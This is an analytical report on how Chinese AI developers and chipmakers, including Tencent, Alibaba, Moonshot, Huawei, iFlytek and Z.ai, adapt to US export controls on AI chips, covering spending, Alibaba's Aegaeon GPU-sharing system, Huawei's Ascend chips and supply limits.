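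Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe had been separate options for Chinese companies renting chips. In November the risk common to all three materialised, and a single American rule now covers them all. Nvidia's instructions to its customers were equally broad. Diversifying across locations has only partly failed, because the rule allows small clusters and provides for licences, but neither is a sufficient basis for planning a flagship model.

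Renting still gave Chinese developers several years of access to Nvidia chips. Moonshot, founded in 2023, released three major models in the 12 months to July 2026. The research group that examined the weights of Chinese models found traces of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's latest one, as one would expect from a company that rents abroad. Moonshot kept those models when the rule took effect, and a developer can go on running and refining its models on whatever hardware it has. Porting to Huawei's Ascend chips was a poor alternative in those years. DeepSeek failed to train a major model on them in 2025, even with Huawei's help. A small laboratory that had spent its money on porting in 2024 might have ended up with neither the software nor the models.

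The argument is a good defence of renting, but a weaker defence of relying on renting alone. Moonshot could have moved some inference to Chinese chips while training on its rented clusters, as larger companies did. It would now have engineers who knew the hardware and perhaps a place in the queue. Buyers of the latest domestic chips, including DeepSeek, face waits of more than a year, according to Ho. If Moonshot orders now, the chips may arrive after the middle of 2027, too late for K4 even on its delayed schedule.

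## Tencent and Alibaba: stockpiles, thriftier use and in-house chips

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the e-commerce group Alibaba both rent out computing power and train their own models. Tencent's models are called Hunyuan, or Hy, and Alibaba's are called Qwen. Both companies face the same American rules, but Tencent buys its AI chips, while Alibaba also designs its own.

Tencent and Alibaba publish quarterly accounts and answer analysts' questions, so outsiders can follow their responses to the restrictions more easily than those of private developers. But their executives have reasons to sound confident about chip supply when talking to investors, and neither company publishes its mix of chips.

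### Tencent's stockpile runs short

Tencent's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, was about 77 billion yuan in 2024, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q2 revenue climbs 11 percent on AI-driven ad gains* (2026). That was about three times the 2023 figure. The company's strategy chief, James Mitchell, told analysts in a March 2025 discussion of the results that DeepSeek's work had shown how much more training developers could get from the GPUs they already had.

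A month later Washington stopped sales of the H20. On Tencent's May 2025 earnings call, its president, Martin Lau, said the company had stockpiled enough chips to train several more generations of models. He expected Chinese chips and more efficient software to help with inference.

By November 2025 the shortage was costing Tencent sales. Lau said that Tencent put its own needs ahead of renting chips to customers (Mo and Goh, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). He also said that the company had enough GPUs for internal use and that cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes)* (2025) reports that operating capital expenditure fell 18 per cent from a year earlier, to 12 billion yuan, because of changes in supply, and that Tencent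 lowered its spending forecast for the year.

Tencent had customers and cash but couldn't get enough chips, so it absorbed the constraint by giving up cloud revenue to keep chips for its own models and applications.

Spending rose quickly in 2026. According to Longport, Tencent planned in March to at least double its investment in Hunyuan and new AI products. The third-quarter figure in the table below comes from The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, and the others come from The Standard.

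| Period | Tencent's capital expenditure (billion yuan) | What its managers told investors about chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 77 | The stockpile will last for several more generations of models (May 2025) |
| 2025 | about 79 | The shortage is holding back cloud sales (November 2025) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | More Chinese-designed chips are on the way (August 2026) |
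| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | The next model may take longer to train (November 2026) |

In the first nine months of 2026 Tencent spent 166 billion yuan, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of the money went to new suppliers. Primary Ignition's *Tencent Q2 2026 Revenue Tops Estimates, but Profit Misses* (2026) reports that managers expected to spend more in the second half of the year as more Chinese-designed ASICs, chips built for a narrow range of tasks such as AI arithmetic, became available.

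Tencent also made large advance payments for computing capacity, which it does not count as capital expenditure. Tencent (2026) reported second-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of minus 13.8 billion yuan. Without the advance payments it would have been plus 37.6 billion, so the payments came to about 51 billion. The third-quarter figures in *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) imply a further 86 billion in advance payments. At the end of June Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt, and three months later it had 13.7 billion more debt than cash.

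Paying in advance reserves capacity but does not protect the buyer if the seller is later barred from providing it. 卫夕指北 reports that some of Tencent's prepaid contracts ended after the November rule on remote access.

### "It sets everyone back"

On an earnings call on 18 November 2026, two days after BIS announced the rule, Lau said, "It sets everyone back in China." According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), he said every company now had less advanced compute, no matter when it had begun leasing or building abroad. He expected the next version of Tencent's model to take longer to train.

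His remark is partly reassuring for investors, since a delay that affects every Chinese developer need not lower Tencent's position among them, but it offers no reassurance about American competitors. The rule also hurts some Chinese developers more than others, because those with fewer chips in China have less computing power to rely on.

Tencent's managers were much more confident about inference. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports Mitchell as saying that Chinese chips already worked well for efficient models such as Hy4 flash, the cheaper version of Tencent's latest model, and processed far more tokens than he had expected a year earlier. He also said that Chinese chips could handle the work behind the company's cloud growth, which came mainly from its office assistant, WorkBuddy, and from selling access to models, according to HK01's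 *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Cloud revenue grew by 35 per cent in the third quarter, and Tencent had begun giving more compute to outside customers again.

Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業绩公布* (2026) puts WorkBuddy's traffic at more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At the speeds Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, processing that many tokens would occupy roughly 94,000 to 145,000 chips of Huawei's Ascend 950 class. The true number could be very different, because WorkBuddy runs many models and Tencent has not disclosed how much of the traffic other companies handle. But Tencent clearly needs Chinese chips in large numbers, even if each one works well.

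### How Aegaeon shares one GPU among several models

Alibaba has published one of its methods for getting more inference out of scarce chips. The system, Aegaeon, lets several language models take turns on the same GPU. Engineers at Alibaba Cloud and researchers at Peking University presented it in October 2025 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference.

Alibaba Cloud's marketplace offers customers many models, and a model must be in a GPU's memory before it can answer. Providers therefore keep GPUs ready even for models that receive only occasional requests. In Alibaba's marketplace, 17.7 per cent of the GPUs served 1.35 per cent of the requests.

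One remedy is to load a model when a request arrives and free the GPU when the answer is finished. But language models take many seconds to write an answer, so a large share of them are busy at any moment even if each gets few requests. If requests for each model arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and each takes T seconds to answer, the share of models with a request in progress is

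1 − e^(−λT).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider offers 100 models, each model gets one request every 50 seconds on average, and an answer takes 20 seconds. Then λT is 0.4 and the share is 33 per cent, so the provider still needs about 33 GPUs if each can hold one model. Another remedy is to keep several models in a GPU's memory at once, but there is usually room for only two or three.

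Aegaeon switches a GPU between models in the middle of their answers. This works because a GPU can generate text faster than a person reads it. If a GPU produces a token every 25 milliseconds and the provider promises users one every 100 milliseconds, one second of work yields 40 tokens, enough to supply a user for four seconds. The GPU can spend the other three seconds on other models without the user noticing a pause.

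Switching uses up some of this spare time. The system must save the cache of keys and values for the unfinished answers, load the next model's weights and restore that model's own cache. In the example, one GPU could serve four models in rotation if a switch took no time, three if it took a third of a second, and only one if it took three seconds. The engineers therefore worked mostly on making the switch faster. They kept the inference software running between models instead of restarting it, managed the GPU's memory directly and overlapped transfers of the cache with other work. They reported cutting the switching delay by 97 per cent.

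Users have nothing to read until the first token arrives, so Aegaeon reads prompts and produces that token on separate GPUs from those that generate the rest of the answer. Where possible, the first-token GPUs group requests for the same model so that they switch between models less often.

Alibaba tested Aegaeon in its marketplace for more than three months, on dozens of models with up to 72 billion parameters. The number of Nvidia H20s needed to serve them fell from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82 per cent compared with giving each model its own GPUs. A single GPU could support up to seven models. The company measured this on its own service, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The result applies only to this group of rarely used models. A popular model already keeps its GPUs busy and leaves little time to share, and a much larger model would take longer to load.

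None of this reduces the computing power needed for training. Aegaeon uses time when a GPU would otherwise be idle or generating text faster than anyone can read it. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model without a break and nobody is reading the output, so switching a chip to another model would only delay the run.

Alibaba could put the 979 H20s it saved to other uses, but they would add little to a training cluster. In total processing performance (TPP), they equal about 146 H100s, less than a fifth of the 757 that a foreign data centre may offer Chinese customers without a licence.

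### T-Head and the 20-gigawatt target

Alibaba's longer-term response is to design its own chips through its T-Head unit. By February 2026 T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips, and more than 60 per cent of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That count does not measure total compute, since an older inference chip may have a small fraction of the power of a training chip. Morgan Stanley expected Alibaba to take about 5 per cent of China's domestic AI chip market in 2026, compared with 62 per cent for Huawei, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

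T-Head has since announced faster designs. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, ABC News reports. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Sean (2026) in *Alibaba Cloud*. Also in September, Alibaba set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. The target measures how much electricity the sites can draw and does not specify which chips they will contain.

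Two months later, chip supply had become the main doubt about the plan. On 19 November Alibaba reported that revenue from its cloud and chip business had grown by 53 per cent to 61 billion yuan in the September quarter. That evening Wu told analysts that the 20-gigawatt target might have to come down. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new export controls would affect products and services in 2027, although Alibaba's work on domestic compute had gone better than the company first expected. He forecast cloud growth of 30 to 45 per cent in 2027 and at least 50 per cent in 2028, when Chinese chips should be more plentiful.

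Few companies estimate so clearly what a restriction may cost them. If quarterly cloud revenue kept growing at 53 per cent a year, it would rise from 61 billion yuan to about 93 billion a year later. At Wu's forecast rates it would reach 79 to 88 billion, which is 5 to 14 billion yuan less. Growth might have slowed without the rule, so this is an upper estimate of its effect.

JPMorgan analysts thought the direct effect would be small. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, they estimated that overseas AI services brought in less than 10 per cent of Alibaba's cloud revenue. But the estimate covers only sales abroad, and a company can also use foreign data centres to train models it sells at home. Wu's lower forecast suggests Alibaba expects an effect on its wider business.

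Alibaba plans to replace much of the lost supply itself. Caixin reports that Alibaba expects T-Head to provide most of its additional AI compute after 2027. In TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu says total capital expenditure may fall somewhat but Alibaba will invest more in domestic compute and its supply chain. He expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head's output grows. Sean reports that Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter and that the company expects it to turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

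Using T-Head's chips for training would be a larger step. Fong writes in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that the next Qwen model is already training on Alibaba's own chips. The article, an opinion column, does not specify whether this means pre-training or a later stage. If Alibaba has pre-trained a leading model on T-Head hardware, it has gone further than DeepSeek is known to have gone with Huawei's chips.

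Designing its own chips also protects Alibaba only partly, because T-Head still depends on foundries, which are subject to American rules too. But Alibaba controls the design, the software and which customers get the chips first. This gives it an advantage over Tencent, which has to queue for Huawei's chips.

### The H200s that Beijing held back

Beijing, as well as Washington, has made it harder for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips. The Chinese government has urged them to use domestic chips, and according to The Straits Times, Reuters reported on 5 November 2026 that Chinese authorities had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), these chips equal about 60 per cent of the overseas compute that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026.

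Beijing's policy makes some sense if its aim is a domestic chip industry. Every H200 that Tencent installs could mean one fewer order for Huawei or T-Head, and chipmakers need orders to pay for better products. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of controlled goods filed more patents after the 2007 American controls, the kind of response Beijing presumably wants. But the policy hurts developers now, and the benefit may go to another company.

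How much Tencent and Alibaba lose depends on which chip they cannot import. According to Morgan Stanley data cited by The Next Web, Huawei's Ascend 950 and a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, produce 50 to 150 per cent more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20. A company that cannot import H20s may therefore lose little in inference. Losing the H200 matters more, particularly for training, because it has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance.

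Nvidia had not yet lost the Chinese market, although The Next Web wrote in mid-2026 that its share had effectively fallen to zero. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put the share at 55 per cent for 2025. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue for 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter were $2.4 billion, about 80 per cent of that average.

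Nvidia stopped these shipments itself, although it held American licences. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's forecast included no more of these licensed sales. ABC News links the halt to a harder line on China after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Huang returned on 23 November, but by then the board had set up a committee to oversee national-security risks and export-control compliance, according to The Straits Times.

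A Chinese company can now receive an H200 on the mainland only if Washington licenses the sale, Beijing approves it and Nvidia is willing to supply the chip. Nvidia chips are therefore a poor basis for a 2027 budget, even if BIS keeps issuing licences.

### Moving the 2027 budget

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to change their chip budgets, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report of 2 December 2026 in The Straits Times that cites four people familiar with the matter. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. If it lost access to Nvidia altogether, it would spend most of the money with Chinese suppliers.

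Huawei is expected to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, and is moving part of that spending to its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance is also shifting towards its own chips while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. The three companies did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

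Half of 30 billion yuan is 15 billion, less than a fifth of Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the full 30 billion is 37 per cent of that quarter's total. Capital expenditure covers much more than chips, and the source gave 30 billion as a minimum, but the comparison suggests that Nvidia was already a fairly small part of Tencent's plans for 2027. The shift would add to diversification that was under way before the November rule.

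The same sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Reuters' sources say domestic chip production cannot keep up with demand, so some of the money diverted from Nvidia may stay unspent. The companies would then absorb that part of the restriction by having less compute.

A slowdown could have other causes. Tencent has moved into net debt, and Lau expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028, which would be a reason to delay some purchases. Tencent's public forecast, which Mitchell gave to analysts, was that cash spending would fluctuate around its peak through 2027, but one of Reuters' sources expected overall spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026. The company may have revised its plans in the two weeks between the statements, or they may refer to different measures of spending.

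Both companies are diversifying their chip supply while absorbing part of the constraint. Tencent is adding Chinese suppliers for inference and accepting a slower schedule for its next Hunyuan model. Alibaba is expanding T-Head and has lowered its growth forecast for the period until T-Head can deliver enough chips. Neither has announced that it will stop using Nvidia chips for training.

They have also not settled how much money to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. That may become clearer by February, the deadline for existing data centres to get licences. If Tencent keeps some of its foreign capacity, it will have less reason to pay for porting its training software, and it might have bought better chips abroad with any money it committed to Chinese ones in December.

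Waiting is also risky because queues for domestic chips are long, and chips ordered in late February could arrive after those a competitor ordered in December. Tencent and Alibaba can reduce this risk by ordering some domestic chips now, since they will need them for inference whatever the US government decides.

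## iFlytek, Z.ai and Huawei: working under the Entity List

The Chinese companies Huawei, iFlytek and Z.ai have had much less reason than Tencent and Alibaba to hope that the US government will license sales of Nvidia chips to them, because all three are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019, and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the Beijing laboratory behind the GLM models, in January 2025. iFlytek and Z.ai have turned to Huawei for chips, and Huawei has had to find a way to make them without its old manufacturer.

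### What a listing takes away

Chip controls apply to particular products and destinations. Until April 2025, for example, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence because the chip was not powerful enough to be covered. The Entity List applies to particular companies, and it covers ordinary components, software and technical information as well as advanced chips. A licence is required even if the listed company is only an intermediary in the sale.

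| Company | In force from | Reason the US government gave | How officials treat licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 16 May 2019 | An indictment on 13 counts, including breaches of US sanctions on Iran | Presume denial |
| iFlytek | 9 October 2019 | Involvement in repression and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | Presume denial, except for a few categories judged case by case |
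| Z.ai | 16 January 2025 | AI research that advances China's military modernisation | Presume denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms for Huawei in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) and for iFlytek in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which also named the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime. The Federal Register notice for Z.ai (2025) covers ten companies in the group, so Z.ai could not simply buy through a subsidiary.

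The effect of a listing depends on its timing as much as its terms. iFlytek lost its American suppliers three years before the first AI chip controls. Z.ai was already unable to buy the best Nvidia chips when it was listed (TechCentral, 2025), so it mainly lost access to weaker chips and everything else American. Z.ai called the decision baseless. In a statement that Geopolitechs published in translation, it said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had all the core technology for large models.

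In the earlier invented example of a second chip platform, a listing is close to setting *p*, the share of years under restriction, at 1. Porting then breaks even in nine months if the new supplier can deliver 40 extra units of compute a year, but takes three years if it can deliver only 10. The developer's decision is easy in either case, but the time to break even depends almost entirely on the supplier, which for these firms is Huawei.

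### How Huawei lost TSMC

Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and used to have TSMC make them. The 2019 listing cut it off from American suppliers but left it free to use foreign factories. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US restricts export to Huawei of certain items*, a rule in May 2020 aimed to stop Huawei from getting around the listing by having foreign manufacturers make chips it designed.

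The rule covered foreign factories that used certain American software or equipment to make chips to Huawei's designs, even if they relied on only one essential American machine. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) explains that foundries therefore had to give up American technology or stop supplying Huawei. Few foundries could do without American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) widened the rule in August, and JD Supra reports that Huawei could receive chips already in production only until 14 September 2020.

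That left SMIC, which can make chips with a 7-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more computing power from the same area of silicon. Nvidia's last 7-nanometre AI chip was the A100, released in 2020.

However, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article, that SMIC did not make most of Huawei's recent AI chips. They write that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others found TSMC silicon in every Ascend 910B and 910C sample they examined. Huawei allegedly bought about $500 million of this silicon through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Malay Mail (2025) reports that a chip found in a 910B system matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that Washington added Sophgo to the Entity List at the same time as Z.ai.

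Patel and colleagues put the total at 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. They calculate that these would make 800,000 Ascend 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs, which contain two dies each. If they are right, Huawei made up for losing TSMC partly by evading the restrictions, and Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how many of the chips China can make.

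### A weaker chip that may be more useful

Huawei's current chips are the 910C and two versions of the Ascend 950. Most of the figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and those for the 950DT come from Epoch AI. The TPP values are calculated from the published speeds.

| Chip | Planned release | Arithmetic speed (thousand trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
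|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 0.78, on 16-bit numbers | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second | 0.78 TB a second |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1, on 8-bit numbers | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB a second | 2 TB a second |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1, on 8-bit numbers | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB a second | 2 TB a second |

Huawei's 950 has about a third less total processing performance (TPP) than its older 910C, and both are well below the 15,832 of Nvidia's H200. But the 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point mode that DeepSeek uses for training, so a developer may have to use 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at 780 trillion operations a second. The 950 can do 1,000 trillion in the 8-bit format, and its links are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

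The two versions of the 950, the PR and the DT, use the same die with different memory. Huawei intends the PR for recommendation systems and for prefill, the arithmetic-heavy stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The DT has faster memory for writing answers and for training. Epoch AI notes that Huawei also gave the 950 less logic silicon than the 910C has. A company short of factory capacity might well make that choice, since it can get more chips from each wafer.

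### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting many more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips so that each can exchange data directly with all the others. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The comparison below uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for the price, which comes from Sigrid Wang.

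| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (thousand trillion operations a second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB a second | 576 TB a second | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Price | about $8 million | no list price | – |

Huawei's system performs better on every measure but needs more than five times as many chips. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which send data as light. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia planned a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They still consider Huawei's way of linking chips a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling in early 2025.

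The large pool of memory suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. Huawei's technical paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), uses DeepSeek's models as its main example.

The CloudMatrix's higher power consumption adds little to its cost. Matching its speed would take 1.7 of Nvidia's racks, which would draw about 242 kilowatts, 317 less than Huawei's system. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $220,000 a year, or less than 3 per cent of the purchase price. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity but is short of silicon, so a design that uses more power suits it.

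At $8 million, the CloudMatrix costs about $27,000 per thousand trillion operations a second. Nvidia's rack is cheaper per unit of speed if it sells for less than $4.8 million. Each CloudMatrix also uses 768 large dies, which are in short supply in China, and leaves fewer chips for other customers.

TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes the next step, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips. It also describes a "SuperCluster" of more than 500,000 chips. By one fairly generous estimate, a single SuperCluster would use every Ascend 950 Huawei could make in 2026.

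### How many chips Huawei makes

That estimate comes from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. He also collects the other public estimates for 2025, which differ by a factor of two.

| Source of the estimate | AI chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, for Huawei | 200,000–300,000 | – | – |
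| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – | – |
| McGuire's middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire's aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

Huawei's revenue allows a rough check on the estimates. According to The Next Web, the company took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected $12 billion for 2026. If all of that came from CloudMatrix systems at $8 million each, it would amount to 360,000 chips in 2025 and 576,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure fits the estimates well. The 2026 figure is far below McGuire's middle case, but the real number could be higher because chips sold in plainer servers probably cost less.

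### SMIC, memory and TSMC

SMIC's manufacturing capacity is one limit on these numbers. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, with more coming in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. SMIC also makes chips for many other customers, and some of the chips it produces are defective. Its capacity depends on foreign equipment too. Guo Shan of Hutong told The Straits Times that the shortage could get worse if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill to press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China.

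High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would complete only 200,000–300,000 chips for lack of memory. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, from April 2025, in which Patel and colleagues put Huawei's stock at 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. Huawei may have already used or set aside much of the stock, or the later estimate may have corrected the earlier one.

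Patel and colleagues also described a way around the ban on memory, which covered memory sold by itself but not memory attached to a permitted chip. They said a Taiwanese company had Samsung memory soldered very lightly to a cheap chip and shipped the pair to China, where buyers could remove the memory.

Huawei has since announced two kinds of its own high-bandwidth memory for the 950 series. If it can produce them in volume, the main bottleneck of 2025 will ease. The specifications do not show whether it can, and DeepSeek's long wait for 950s suggests that supply was still short in late 2026.

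The newest limit affects Huawei's domestic competitors first. Until November 2026, TSMC could test whether a Chinese customer's design was under the American thresholds and, if it was, make the chip without a licence. Rules that took effect on 19 November ended this and presume that advanced chips for these customers need a licence. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below. Without a licence, these customers can generally get only 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

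Huawei lost access to TSMC six years ago, so the change does not affect it directly. But another source said that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process just before the rule. If they move their orders to SMIC, which is already nearly full, Huawei will have to share SMIC's capacity with them. The developers that depend on Huawei would then receive fewer chips, even though they had no business with TSMC either.

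### Can Huawei catch up?

McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. He compares the two companies' published plans and finds that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei does not plan a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire also finds that Huawei cannot close the gap by making more chips. In his aggressive case, Huawei produces 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even 100 times the output in 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

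McGuire takes the weaker 950 as a sign that SMIC cannot make chips as good as those Huawei got from TSMC. He adds that the 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers rated its performance at 60 per cent of an H100's, although its TPP is about 80 per cent of the H100's.

McGuire's case is strong on relative power, and only very large errors in his production figures would overturn it. It is weaker as a guide to what Chinese developers can do. TPP does not account for the 950's 8-bit mode or its faster links. McGuire says that counting short number formats would widen the American lead, which was true of the 910C but is less so of the 950. He also compares Huawei with Nvidia's entire worldwide output, while a company such as iFlytek needs to know how many chips it can buy and whether they work.

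The evidence for progress is better on that question. Morgan Stanley found that the Ascend 950 can outperform Nvidia's H20, which is a low bar but the right comparison for companies that used H20s for inference. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 per cent in 2026. It also seems to have kept to its schedule for the 950DT. Converge Digest reported that the chip was due in the last quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek reported customer traffic on it by 1 December.

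Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that analysts were underestimating Chinese chip factories, which were still receiving foreign tools and materials. McGuire thinks the controls on those tools have stopped SMIC at 7 nanometres. Both could be right for a few years, because a foundry can make many more 7-nanometre chips without being able to make more advanced ones. Huawei would then supply more compute to China each year while its chips fell further behind Nvidia's.

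### What iFlytek and Z.ai have trained on Ascend

iFlytek has relied on Huawei for longest. In October 2023 the two companies announced Feixing-1, a platform of Ascend chips for training large models, and iFlytek has since presented its Spark language models as the product of Chinese hardware. Z.ai's most specific claim is newer and smaller. In January 2026 it said that it had trained GLM-Image, which generates pictures, entirely on Huawei's servers and software. An image model needs much less compute than a flagship language model, so the claim shows that the software works from start to finish but not that it can sustain a run on many thousands of chips.

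Both claims are hard to check, and the companies making them gain favour in Beijing by doing so. Anyone with an Ascend machine can test whether a published model runs on it, but training happens once, in private. The study of Chinese models' weights by Will DePue's group suggests a partial test, if someone can reproduce the random numbers that Ascend chips generate.

Other companies' work makes the claims more believable. Hugging Face reports that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, and that Baidu continued pre-training a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 is evidence against the claims.

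At the CloudMatrix price of about $21,000 a chip, the 27,000 Ascend chips in Cunningham's example of a large training run would cost roughly $560 million, more than the approximately $410 million Z.ai raised in its last funding round before the listing. Z.ai could rent the chips, use fewer of them for longer, or train a smaller model, but each of these would leave it behind a competitor with Nvidia hardware.

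### The delay to GLM-5.5

Z.ai has already had to settle for a smaller model once. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, according to two people cited in a Reuters report in The Business Times. GLM-5.5 did not come out that month. In late November, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a reworked version of an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says changes to the architecture let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

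Model size matters a good deal to a company short of chips. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.5's weights alone would fill the memory of 24 Ascend 950PRs, while GLM-5.4's fit on six.

One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation (see the next section). The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that new American limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Nobody quoted in the Reuters report blamed Ascend chips. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

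The second reason is surprising, because the November rule concerns rented American chips and Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 22 months. If the rule can delay its flagship, Z.ai was probably still counting on rented Nvidia chips, or expected its supply of Chinese chips to shrink as other developers began to compete for them. Relying on rented Nvidia chips would not necessarily have been illegal, given BIS's earlier advice on renting, but it would mean that Z.ai had replaced American hardware much less completely than its listing suggests.

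### Did the head start help?

When the rules tightened for everyone in November 2026, iFlytek had been without American suppliers for seven years and Z.ai for nearly two. If being forced to replace those suppliers gives a company an advantage, that advantage should have appeared then.

It appeared to some extent in engineering, where Z.ai's work on Ascend was well ahead of Moonshot's. Z.ai was also still among the leading open-weight developers. In autumn 2025, its GLM-4.6 was the highest-rated open-weight model on LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. That was nine months after the listing, when the company may still have been using Nvidia chips it had bought earlier.

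The software advantage does not last long, however, because later companies can use the work of the first ones to port. DeepSeek's published inference code runs on the Ascend 950, and anyone can now start from it. Later customers also benefit when Huawei fixes faults that early customers found. A company that ported in 2023 had to work with immature tools and older chips.

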